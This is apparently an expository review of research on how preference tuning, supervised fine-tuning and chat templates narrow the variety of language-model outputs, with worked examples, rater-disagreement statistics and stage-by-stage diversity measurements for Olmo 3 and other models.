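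Li, Li and colleagues, who proposed an alternative training method in May 2026, still hold the older explanation that reverse KL causes collapse. They say reverse KL reinforces the first high-reward solution that training finds. The two accounts are partly compatible, because GX-Chen and colleagues describe the result of perfect training, while Li and colleagues describe how a model gets stuck before reaching that result.

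### Turning a split vote into one winner

The rewards in the example were simply given. In practice they come from raters, who may disagree about whether a student who failed an exam needs sympathy or practical advice. The usual reward model follows the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that a rater prefers reply a to reply b depends only on the difference between two scores:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(r(a) − r(b))])

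As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, this assumes that all raters share the same underlying preference. If a share p of them choose sympathy, the best-fitting reward gap is log[p/(1 − p)]. Substituting this gap into the ratio for the optimum gives

π*(sympathy)/π*(advice) = [π_ref(sympathy)/π_ref(advice)] · [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β)

Training thus raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β. This is the main theoretical result of Slocum and colleagues. Suppose the reference model gives sympathy and advice equally often:

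| Raters who prefer sympathy | Sympathy at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | about 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | about 100% |

If raters prefer sympathy to practical advice by only 51 to 49, the optimal policy at β = 0.01 still gives sympathy 98% of the time. This can happen even if no rater dislikes practical advice.

The problem can compound when replies differ in several ways. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) notes that a user in the minority on formality, detail and communication style gets a model that is wrong for them on all three. If 60% of people hold the majority view on each and the three are independent, a model that follows the majority on all three fully suits only about 22% of people.

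A single score also doesn't show why a vote was close. Raters may split evenly because they find two replies equally good, or because half strongly want one and half strongly want the other. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) explains that the Bradley–Terry formula records both cases as a small reward gap and does not represent the disagreement.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied how a single reward ranks more than two options. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. They proved that with enough comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the fitted reward ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others.

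The Borda winner can be a reply that no rater ranks first. Suppose half the raters rank four replies, from best to worst, as sympathy, a blend of sympathy and advice, a joke, and advice. The other half rank them as advice, the blend, the joke, and sympathy. The blend always beats the joke and wins half its comparisons with each of the other two, for an average of 67%. Sympathy and advice average 50% each, so the blend gets the highest reward, and with a low β the model gives almost no other reply. The blend may be a sensible choice if the model can give only one reply, but neither group would get its first choice by default.

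Comparisons also don't record how much a choice matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose raters are mostly from high-income families. Most of them prefer replies that don't discuss the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training makes the assistant mention the grant less often, which helps the majority slightly and hurts the students who need it. Similarly, a few raters may badly need the date of the resit while most only slightly prefer kind words.

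*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of replies to mostly real user requests. Raters diverged on 39% of pairs in the first dataset and 24% in the second. The researchers classified samples of these disagreements by hand, allowing more than one cause for each. Length played a part in 38% of the sampled disagreements in the first dataset and 44% in the second, taste in creative writing in 14% and 22%, and errors in the replies in 14% and 24%.

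Disagreement between raters hardly affected the scores of reward models trained on these data. One model, trained on scores combined across raters, predicted helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. It separated the two replies by 1.57 points on average when raters agreed and by 1.34 when they strongly disagreed. This is worse than the Bradley–Terry calculation suggests, since a model that matched the raters' split would score the replies in contested pairs close together. One likely reason is that developers often keep only the majority's choice, so a 60–40 split and a unanimous vote look the same in the training data. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) raises a similar objection to DPO, which treats each recorded preference as certain.

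Favoring the majority can also be useful. Slocum and colleagues note that raters of one widely used dataset disagreed 37% of the time, and that much of this is thought to be random error. If one rater in five misreads the question, a model that gives the majority's answer nearly 100% of the time instead of 80% makes fewer mistakes. This helps when raters are trying to identify a fact, but it is harmful when they disagree because they have different needs. Disagreements over condolences probably mostly reflect different needs, although almost everyone would agree that some condolences are bad.

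### Preference collapse

Even a reward model that represented raters perfectly would not solve the problem. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a standard called "preference matching", under which a model answering questions of opinion or taste should give each answer in proportion to its support among raters. With two replies, the RLHF optimum meets this standard for every possible split only if β = 1 and the reference model has no preference between them, but real reference models nearly always prefer one.

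Suppose the reference model gives sympathy 99 times for every piece of practical advice, but 70% of raters prefer advice. At β = 1, the optimal model still gives sympathy about 98% of the time, so the raters have almost no effect. At β = 0.1, it gives advice about 98% of the time, so the 30% who prefer sympathy have almost no effect. A β of about 0.16 would match the raters' 70/30 split, but another prompt would need a different value. Xiao and colleagues call this bias "preference collapse" when it is so extreme that the model virtually disregards a minority preference. They also show that replacing KL with another f-divergence does not remove the bias.

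Xiao and colleagues looked for this pattern in two open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, by generating two replies to each prompt and comparing their probabilities. The reference models usually gave one reply nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward models' preferences were much more even. Differences in reply length weaken this as evidence of lost variety. A reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long reply is almost always far less likely than a short one, and the researchers suspect that length explains much of the imbalance. A particular 100-word condolence may be extremely improbable even if the model often writes long condolences.

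### What happens on the way to the optimum

So far the argument has concerned the best possible distribution. Training reaches a distribution through many small updates, and these can narrow it further. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that maximizing average reward is enough to cause collapse, even with perfect exploration and no sampling noise. Their simplified model has one adjustable number, or logit, for each possible outcome. If pᵢ is the probability of outcome i and aᵢ is its reward minus the current average, then during training

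d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢ · aᵢ − pⱼ · aⱼ

Training scales the update to each outcome by that outcome's probability. If two outcomes are equally good and better than average, the more common one gains probability faster, which makes its next update larger still.

For example, suppose a model gives sympathy 30% of the time, practical advice 20% and bad replies 50%. Good replies receive a reward of 1 and bad ones receive 0. According to the equation, by the time bad replies fall below 1%, sympathy makes up about 83% of replies and advice 16%, even though both received the same reward throughout. The KL-regularized optimum would have kept their original ratio of 3 to 2, or roughly 60% and 40%.

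Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable, which is too strong for RLHF with a KL penalty. In their simplified setting, exact training with the penalty ends at π*, which keeps the starting odds between equally rewarded answers. They acknowledge that the penalty opposes collapse but argue that it needs careful tuning. Their claim fits better where developers drop the penalty, as some do in RLVR.

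The same team also trained a program on a grid with two equally rewarded goals, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. They used GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task. The program found both goals early in training, but by the end nearly every attempt went to the goal with more paths. If language models behave the same way, replies that can be worded in many ways, such as general sympathy, could have an advantage over equally good but more specific ones.

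Random sampling adds to this effect. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) studies RLVR without a KL penalty, where the objective depends only on the total probability of correct answers. Always giving the same correct answer therefore scores as well as spreading evenly across all of them, so the objective neither favors collapse nor prevents it. Each update uses a small batch of the model's own answers, and by chance some correct answers appear more often than others. Those answers get larger updates and appear more often in the next batch. In a small simulation with three correct answers, training collapsed onto an arbitrary one even when all three started equally likely.

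Rare answers can disappear permanently during training. If the model writes 16 replies per update, a kind of reply with a probability of 2% has only a 28% chance of appearing in the batch. When it is absent, the update does not reinforce it, while other kinds become more likely. As it becomes rarer, it appears in fewer batches and has fewer chances to recover.

An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues shows that the optimum of the training objective does not fully explain where training ends up. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to output either 1 or 2 at random, with equal reward for both. They repeated the training at several values of β, and all but one run ended up producing only one of the two numbers. Most settled on 1, which the model had favored at the start, but others settled on 2. The optimum cannot explain the runs that settled on 2, because 1 would still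 be more likely at the optimum. Chance events in training, amplified by later updates, are a more likely cause.

They found much less narrowing in a more realistic test. They trained a small chat model, Qwen3-1.7B, on real user requests with a learned reward model, then tested it on prompts from NoveltyBench. The average number of distinct answers was 4.01 before GRPO training and 3.96 after, a difference well within the margin of error. An embedding-based diversity score did fall, from 0.220 to 0.193. Since the theory allows for near-total collapse, this modest change suggests that the run was still far from the optimum, or that the rewards were too similar across answers for the optimum to favour only a few.

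### What the theory assumes

Xiao and colleagues assume in their proofs that the model can represent any distribution of replies and that training finds the best one. Real training only approximates both conditions. Developers often stop training before the model starts to exploit flaws in the reward model, which leaves the model closer to the reference distribution. Xiao and colleagues say that early stopping can reduce the bias but not eliminate it, because the target remains the same. Reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model can also keep more variety than the most pessimistic version of the theory suggests.

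The calculations also treat each kind of reply as one item with one reward, but a kind such as "sympathy" covers many texts with different scores. At a low β, the total probability of a kind depends mostly on its highest-scoring texts. The most probable kind may therefore be the one that contains the highest-scoring text, even if another kind has a higher average score.

The objective also assumes that raters have preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some ratings reflect stable preferences, some reflect weak ones that depend on context, and some reflect none. A rater who is not upset and has to choose between two condolences for a stranger may well be guessing. If enough of these guesses lean the same way, the optimal policy amplifies that tendency just as it would a real preference.

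The reference model and the rewards are inputs to the theory. π_ref already includes any narrowing from SFT, and the formula does not determine which replies score higher. If raters tend to prefer familiar wording, as in the typicality bias hypothesis, even a slight preference could make the familiar reply dominate.

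## What in the training data favours the typical answer?

Raters who have to choose between two equally good replies may prefer the one that sounds more familiar. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias and argue that it is a basic cause of mode collapse. Without it, equally good replies would have the same odds relative to each other at the RLHF optimum as they had before training. If familiarity earns a reward, the more familiar reply becomes relatively more likely.

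A base model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, so the paper uses a text's probability under a base model as a measure of how typical it is. The reward then has two main parts:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_ref(y)

Here r_true is the reply's real quality, and α is the weight that raters give to typicality. (The full version has a third term, which is the same for every reply to a prompt and so cancels out.) In the optimum from the previous section, the typicality term contributes a factor of exp(α · log π_ref(y)/β), which is the same as π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β. Combining this with the π_ref(y) already there gives

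π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally good replies, the last factor is constant, so only the exponent γ changes their relative probabilities. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which makes likely replies more likely and unlikely ones less likely, much as lowering the temperature does.

Suppose the three consoling replies from the previous section have the same starting probabilities as before but are now equally good, and that α is 0.5.

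| Reply | Reference model | Optimum, β = 1 (γ = 1.5) | Optimum, β = 0.1 (γ = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | 50% | 58% | 95% |
| A question about what happened | 30% | 27% | 4% |
| Reassurance about the resit | 20% | 15% | 0.4% |
| **Effective number of answers** | 2.8 | 2.6 | 1.2 |

The shares in the last column come from dividing 0.5⁶ (about 0.0156), 0.3⁶ (about 0.0007) and 0.2⁶ (about 0.00006) by their sum. Sympathy's lead over the question grows from 5:3 to about 21:1, although no rater thinks sympathy is the better reply.

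### Do raters prefer typical text?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues cite several findings in psychology as reasons to expect a bias towards typical answers. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. They also see ideas that come to mind easily as more likely, and are less critical of information that fits their beliefs. The researchers did not test which of these tendencies affect how people rate an assistant's replies.

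They estimated α using HelpSteer, a dataset with separate human ratings for each reply's correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and computed each reply's average log-probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. They then fitted the Bradley–Terry formula to see how well the difference in these averages predicted which reply raters found more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of about 0.07. At these values, a reply that is one standard deviation more typical than its rival is rated more helpful about 59% of the time. Across all 28,283 pairs, with an adjustment for correctness, α was lower, at 0.46 to 0.49.

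However, the formula measures typicality by the log-probability of the whole reply, while the estimate uses the average per token. For replies of 200 tokens, an α of 0.57 per token gives γ = 1 + 0.57/(200β), or about 1.03 at β = 0.1. An exponent near 6 would apply only to a one-token answer, such as a short name, and the HelpSteer replies are longer than that.

The bias could still matter for longer replies. If sympathetic replies have an average log-probability per token 0.1 higher than jokes, an α of 0.57 adds 0.057 to their reward. This multiplies the odds of a sympathetic reply by about 1.8 at β = 0.1 and by about 300 at β = 0.01. The measured bias is therefore strong enough to cause a collapse when the KL penalty is weak, but at moderate settings its effect would be much milder than the table suggests.

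It is also unclear how much of α is bias. Two equally correct replies can differ in clarity, organization or tone, and a base model may well give the clearer one a higher probability. The regression also does not adjust for length, which may matter. Raters often prefer longer replies, and these tend to score as more typical because text usually gets easier to predict as context builds up.

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found it hard to separate predictability from quality. They tried to collect pairs of stories by one model, Zephyr, that were equally good but differed in predictability. Raising the temperature to 1.3 made the stories less predictable, but it also made some of them incoherent. In one, a map shows a river that, according to the next line, dried up centuries ago. Pairing ordinary stories that happened to differ produced smaller gaps in predictability,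 and some of the less predictable stories still made no sense. When the researchers rated eight pairs without knowing which story was more predictable, they judged the more predictable one better in six. A rater who makes the same choices may simply prefer coherent stories.

Their main experiment followed two open model families, Zephyr and OLMo-2, through post-training. At each stage, the models wrote stories and judged which of two stories was better. Their own writing became more predictable, but their preference for predictable stories grew by less than one percentage point, with an upper bound of about five points for the pairs that differed most. If preference tuning taught models a strong general preference for typical text, they might be expected to show it when judging. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because a model's stated verdict may not reflect the reward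 that shaped its writing. The timing of the change is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. When predictability was measured with a base model from the other family, almost all of the increase came during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before any preference data could have had an effect.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues also checked four preference datasets that mostly lack separate correctness ratings. Raters preferred the reply to which a base model assigned the higher probability 54% to 62% of the time. This comparison did not control for quality, so it adds little to the HelpSteer result. GPT-4 supplied the labels for one of the four datasets, so the bias, if it is one, may not be confined to human raters. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfectly estimated reward preserves whatever bias the raters have, so collecting more data would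 not remove it.

The version of *Verbalized Sampling* presented at ICML 2026 says that typicality bias "plays a central role in mode collapse". The evidence supports only the narrower claim that raters favor typical text somewhat more than correctness explains, which could narrow a model's answers. Emotional replies may be especially susceptible, since raters can seldom choose between two condolences on correctness. But the estimate of α is an average over all the requests in HelpSteer, and α could be larger or smaller for condolences.

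### Elias in the lighthouse

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) tried to trace one repetitive habit back to specific training data. They gave four models five plain prompts, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", and ran each prompt 1,000 times per model. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3. In one of the 20,000 stories, written by Gemini, a lighthouse keeper named Elias tends a captured nebula instead of an oil lamp.

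Another language model picked out the characters' names, their professions and the settings from the stories, and a statistical cutoff selected the 11 most common words. At least one of these words appears in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" is in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1%, "Elias" in 26.5%, "Mara" in 16.7% and "Elara" in 13.1%. The other six are the professions clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor, each in 2% to 7% of the stories. Adding the next 50 words raises the share of stories with at least one listed word to 98%.

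Hamilton and Mimno then looked for the words in 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021 and in Olmo 3's public training data. A classifier separated fiction from other text. The table shows uses per million words for five of the eleven.

| Word | Generated stories | Novels | Pre-training fiction | Post-training fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
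| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| Lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Mayor | 198 | 28 | 16.1 | 27.4 |

"Elias" is about 900 times as common in the generated stories as in the novels. Amateur fiction does not explain this either, since only 50 of 272,600 human-written stories from a Reddit writing forum contain the name. The three names are much more common in post-training fiction than in any of the human writing, which suggests that they come from post-training. The same is not true of all eleven words, since "mayor" and "baker" are at least as common in the novels as in the post-training stories.

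The models also have less in common than one would expect from the headline figure. Gemini used "Elias" about 10,750 times per million words and Claude about 9 times. GPT favored "Mara" and Olmo "Elara", though all four used lighthouses heavily. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) likewise finds that favorite full names depend on the model family: Gemini favors "Aris Thorne" and GPT favors "Elara Voss". It suggests that differences in the stories used for fine-tuning may explain this.

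Lighthouse stories are a small minority even in the post-training data. Of Olmo 3's 78,958 post-training stories, 3.8% contain any of the 11 words. The share rises by stage, from 3.0% of the 68,674 stories in the SFT data to 8.0% of the 6,876 in the DPO data and 10.9% of the 3,408 in the RL data. Imitation in proportion to the data would therefore produce a rate far below 88%.

Part of the gap probably comes from the choice of comparison. Many of the training stories are fan fiction about characters from Japanese media, video games and cartoons, who already have names, so a user who asks for one of those stories won't get a character called Elias. A fairer baseline would be training stories that answer an open request like "Write a story", where the share could be much higher. Preference tuning could also produce a large increase from a small difference in reward. Going from 3.8% to 88.3%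 multiplies the odds by about 190, which requires a reward advantage of roughly 0.5 at β = 0.1, or 0.05 at β = 0.01. This estimate is rough because it treats the share of stories in the data as the model's starting probability, and because 88.3% is the combined figure for all four models.

Hamilton and Mimno suggest that training may favor the stories that are "safest" for work. They found crude humor and adult content throughout the post-training stories, yet Olmo 3 does not typically write such material. A lighthouse keeper is an inoffensive character that no media company owns. They left testing this idea to future work, though Gizmodo led with it in June 2026 as something that "might" explain the stories. The breakdown by dataset gives it little support. The highest rate, 22.8%, is in stories from a safety dataset, but that dataset has only 101 stories. A much larger collection, meant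 to teach models to follow several instructions at once, has nearly the same rate, 20.4% of 1,650 stories.

These counts also do not show where the stories came from. Elara and Elias are so rare in human fiction that other language models probably wrote many of the training stories that contain them. If so, Olmo 3 learned the names from those models' output, and it would still be unclear why those models favored them.

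The particular names may not matter much. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, generated 44,782 stories with 20 models in four languages. When they banned the names that a model was known to overuse, it overused other names instead, and the number of real people's names it used fell by more than half. A sharpened distribution would behave similarly. In the earlier example with γ = 6, if sympathy were banned, the question about what happened would have a 92% share of the two remaining replies.

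### The chat template

The format of the prompt can also narrow a model's answers. Software wraps each user request in a chat template, a fixed layout with special markers for who is speaking, before passing it to the model. Nearly every post-training example uses the same layout. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) suspected that the layout itself had become a cue for the typical answer.

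Five open models answered the same requests with the chat template and as plain text, across nine tasks that included completing stories, answering questions and recommending books. Plain text produced more varied answers in 41 of the 45 comparisons. For Llama 3 8B completing short everyday stories, it doubled the average embedding distance between replies, from 0.19 to 0.38. When asked for random news, the model wrote overwhelmingly about science with the template, but also covered sports, health and politics without it. Asking for creativity inside the template increased variety only slightly on the story tasks.

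The special markers were only part of the cause. Replacing them with meaningless ones in the same layout increased variety only a little, and even the plain words "user" and "assistant" produced much less variety than the bare request. With the template, the model's next-token entropy was also lower from early in the reply, so its output narrowed sooner to one way of answering.

Removing the template may partly undo the effects of post-training rather than reveal variety the assistant already had. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the template and then tested it without one. Its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 39% to 24%, close to the base model's 26%, and its score for following explicit instructions fell from 31% to 16%, slightly below the base model's. A reward model also preferred the answers written with the template. Some of the extra variety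 may therefore consist of worse answers.

In another comparison, which avoids this problem, they fine-tuned the same model on the same examples without any template, so that training and testing matched. This version was at least as good as the templated one at mathematics and following instructions, and its answers were more varied on eight of the nine tasks. The gain in variety was large for factual questions (0.72 against 0.50) but small on two of the three story tasks (0.40 against 0.36, and 0.39 against 0.38). The template seems to have some effect of its own, but for stories, most of the difference between templated and plain prompts probably reflects how much post-trained behaviour the template triggers. None of the nine tasks involved consoling anyone.

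Karouzos and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that narrowing comes from the model's weights and not the format, but they tested a different change to the format. They kept the chat template but stopped Olmo 3 from writing out its reasoning before it answered, which left the variety of its answers unchanged on nearly every task.

### Separating the explanations

Typicality bias alone is a poor explanation for Elias, because the name is rare in human fiction and a general preference for familiar text ought to favor more common names. It would be a better explanation if Olmo 3's base model already tended to choose "Elias" when asked for a story, but Hamilton and Mimno did not measure this. Human raters cannot have caused the habit directly at the DPO stage. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the preference pairs for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 come from Delta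 Learning, a method that marks a stronger model's reply as better than a weaker model's, so any human bias would have had to reach Olmo 3 through other models.

These explanations fit together better as parts of one process than as alternatives. Example stories could make Elias and Elara somewhat more likely than other names, preference tuning could make them dominant, and the chat template could trigger their use. Typicality bias and a preference for safe content are two possible reasons preference tuning would have this effect. Chance events amplified by later updates could also produce it without any bias in the data.

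Hamilton and Mimno counted only the accepted story in each preference pair. A first test, which would require no training, would be to count the rejected stories too and see whether lighthouse stories are accepted more often than they are rejected. If they are, a researcher could check whether acceptance is best predicted by a story's probability under the base model, the absence of adult or copyrighted material, or its quality as judged by independent readers.

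Establishing the cause would require retraining, which is possible because Olmo 3's training data is public. Researchers would put four copies of the base model through SFT and DPO. The first would train on the full data, and the second on the same data without the roughly 3,000 lighthouse stories. The third would train on preference pairs balanced so that, at equal quality, the more typical story wins half the time. The fourth would train on pairs in which the safer story has no advantage. Each copy would then write a thousand stories, with and without the template.

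If the copy trained without lighthouse stories uses another name just as often, those stories explain why the name is Elias but not why one name dominates. If balancing the pairs for typicality increases the effective number of names and balancing them for safety does not, that would be evidence for typicality bias, and the reverse result would support the safety explanation. The researchers should also test each copy right after SFT, because if the stories are already as narrow then as at the end of training, neither kind of preference can be the main cause.

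## At which stage of training is variety lost, and how much of the loss is removed error?

The idea that RLHF causes mode collapse owes much to janus's 2022 post, *Mysteries of mode collapse*. It compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had post-trained to follow instructions. When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 nearly always replied that there is no one answer, often giving the next token a probability above 99%. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favored 97, while davinci's choices were fairly even, with 42 slightly more likely. Raising the temperature to 1.4 hardly changed the replies about bugs, and at 1.9 they became incoherent. When janus rewrote part of a reply and let the model continue, it often returned to the same ending, once word for word.

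janus later added a correction. Several credible sources had said that OpenAI did not train text-davinci-002 with RLHF. According to *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a 2023 post from the AI safety company Conjecture, OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. That is SFT, although human ratings still had an influence, because they determined which samples the model imitated.

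The Conjecture post also includes results for the random-number prompts on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. This model did not settle on 97, and across four prompts the base model was not consistently more varied than the post-trained ones. Commenters pointed out that OpenAI built both post-trained models from code-davinci-002, not davinci, so some of the contrast janus found may have come from comparing unrelated models.

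One commenter replied that the Conjecture tests used the wrong measure, the entropy of the next token. It can stay high even if every story ends with a wedding party, because each step towards the wedding can be worded in many ways. The same commenter found text-davinci-003 much more repetitive than text-davinci-002 when writing poems. The dispute could not be settled with these models because OpenAI had published little about how it trained them.

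### The first controlled comparisons

Kirk and colleagues avoided this problem by training the models themselves. They started with LLaMA, a base model with 7 billion parameters, and used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries written by people. They then applied RLHF, using about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. For a given post, the RLHF model's summaries were much less varied than the SFT model's in both wording and meaning, though a measure based on contradiction showed no meaningful difference. Across different posts, the RLHF model was only slightly less varied.

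They also tested whether the reward model alone caused the loss of variety. In best-of-16 sampling, the SFT model writes 16 summaries and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, with no further training. Across different posts, these summaries were at least as varied in wording and meaning as ordinary SFT output. The small loss across posts therefore seems to come from the reinforcement learning and not just from the raters' tastes. A stronger KL penalty reduced the variety of summaries of the same post, although in theory it should have kept the model closer to the more varied SFT model.

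The main comparison is between RLHF and SFT, so it does not show how much variety SFT had already removed. Later work disagreed about which stage matters most. Karouzos and colleagues note that previous papers had attributed narrowing to DPO in stories, to the reward step in creative tasks (*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a 2024 workshop paper by O'Mahony's group) and to SFT in reasoning (*Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, 2025). *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* found that SFT made models more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. Reinforcement learning did not reverse this loss.

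### Olmo 3, stage by stage

The most detailed study so far is the one by Karouzos and colleagues, published in April 2026. They tested 13 versions of Olmo 3, all with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, usually with 500 prompts per task and 16 replies per prompt. The versions are the base model and snapshots from three lines of training:

- The Think line produces a reasoning model through SFT, DPO and RLVR. Two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote its roughly 2.3 million SFT examples.
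- The Instruct line goes through the same three stages but answers without writing out its reasoning. Its SFT examples come from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.
- The six RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO and apply reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

The table shows the average change in SBERT distance between replies to the same prompt, in percentage points of the base model's score.

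| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Instruct's SFT stage starts from the Think model produced by SFT, so the two lines are not independent. The first round of SFT cut variety to 38% of the base level, and the second raised it to 62%. SFT therefore reduced variety with one dataset and increased it with another, which is good evidence that the data matters as well as the method. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of models that wrote the examples. That is plausible, but the datasets also differ in other ways, for example in that only the Think data includes long reasoning.

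DPO removed about a tenth of the remaining variety in the Think line, compared with more than a third in the Instruct line. The Think line had less variety left to remove, but this does not fully explain DPO's smaller effect there, since the proportion removed was also smaller.

The RL-Zero training had no KL penalty, so its result is hard to reconcile with the claim by Sinha and colleagues that collapse is inevitable. But the result does not rule out reinforcement learning as a cause of lost variety, because most of the RL-Zero models improved little. They solved 50% to 61% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. Their rewards did not cover creative writing, and a language model acting as judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. Training that barely changes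 how a model writes stories would probably preserve their variety.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. Each cell below gives the changes at SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order.

| Task | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Contested topics (PRISM) | −75, −3, +1 | −65, −11, −1 |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | −56, −6, −1 | −49, −9, −4 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −66, −13, 0 | −8, −48, −12 |
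| News summaries (XSum) | −80, −6, +6 | −37, −44, 0 |
| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) | −60, −8, +6 | −9, −63, −3 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | −64, −6, 0 | −39, +21, −37 |

DPO's large average effect in the Instruct line comes mainly from summaries, mathematics, code and factual questions. On stories and contested topics, the tasks in this table most like emotional ones, most of the loss had already happened by the end of SFT in both lines. The broader Instruct data restored little of the lost variety. On PRISM, variety was 25% of the base level after the first round of SFT and only 35% after the second.

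Karouzos and colleagues describe the Think line's losses on value-laden questions as the steepest, but their results don't fully support this. Both finished models kept only 22% of the base model's variety on PRISM. However, in the Think line, news summaries lost slightly more variety than PRISM did, and WildBench, a set of user requests that the researchers also class as value-laden, kept 52%.

As in stories, wording grew more varied on other open-ended tasks while meaning narrowed. On PRISM, EAD rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.74 in the finished Think model, while SBERT distance fell from 0.41 to 0.09. Some of the rise in EAD may be because base models tend to get stuck repeating the same few sentences. Repeated sentences contain few distinct sequences, so a model that merely stops repeating itself will score higher on EAD.

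### Other model families

Khoriaty and colleagues reported stage-by-stage results for an earlier model, OLMo-2-7B, in June 2026. They sampled ten replies per prompt at each stage and scored them with their surprise-based measure. They cut all replies to a given prompt to the same length so that longer answers could not distort the comparison. They also dropped prompts with very short replies, which left 150 general requests from AlpacaEval and 39 prompts from NoveltyBench.

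In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) used a simpler measure on two other model families. Liu asked each model 200 TruthfulQA questions, ten times each, and grouped answers that shared enough two-character sequences. The table shows the share of the base model's score that remained after each stage. The two OLMo 2 rows are not comparable with the other two because the measures differ.

| Model and task | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
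|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, general requests | 68% | 59% | 58% |
| OLMo 2, NoveltyBench | 77% | 65% | 63% |
| Zephyr (from Mistral 7B), TruthfulQA | 93% | 86% | no such stage |
| Tülu 3 (from Llama 3.1 8B), TruthfulQA | 95% | not measured separately | 98% |

In OLMo 2, SFT accounts for about three-quarters of the total loss of variety on general requests and a little under two-thirds on NoveltyBench. Part of this may come from the prompt format, because the base model received the bare request while the later versions received it in a chat template, which can itself make answers less varied. The format difference does not affect the comparison between SFT and DPO, and DPO still reduced variety. Most of the change also came at SFT in Nik Khah and Bahreini's experiment with stories.

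Liu concludes that DPO causes the narrowing, not SFT, because the number of questions, out of 200, on which all ten answers fell into one group rose from zero to three (1.5%) after SFT and to eight (4%) after DPO. However, the average number of groups fell by about the same amount at each stage, from 9.28 to 8.63 after SFT and then to 8.01 after DPO. Next-token entropy fell more at DPO than at SFT, from 1.18 to 1.06 nats (a unit like the bit) after SFT and then to 0.78 after DPO. The comparison between the two stages therefore depends partly on whether one measures tokens or answers, as one would expect from the work by O'Mahony's group.

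The size of the effect varied widely between model families. For the aligned version of Qwen3-14B, all ten answers fell into one group on 28.5% of questions, compared with 1% for its base version. The figure was 5.5% for Llama 3.2 3B, 1% for Mistral 7B Instruct and 0.5% for Tülu 3. Intermediate snapshots of Qwen3 are not public, so the training stage that caused the largest effect cannot be identified.

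Answer length also strongly affects the measured rate. Liu normally cut answers off at 40 tokens. In a test with 50 questions, raising the limit to 200 tokens reduced Qwen's rate from 32% to 8%. Longer answers share fewer short sequences even when they make the same point, so part of this drop comes from the measure itself. On a set of 790 questions, the rate was 40% under the usual method and 79% when Liu grouped answers by embedding similarity.

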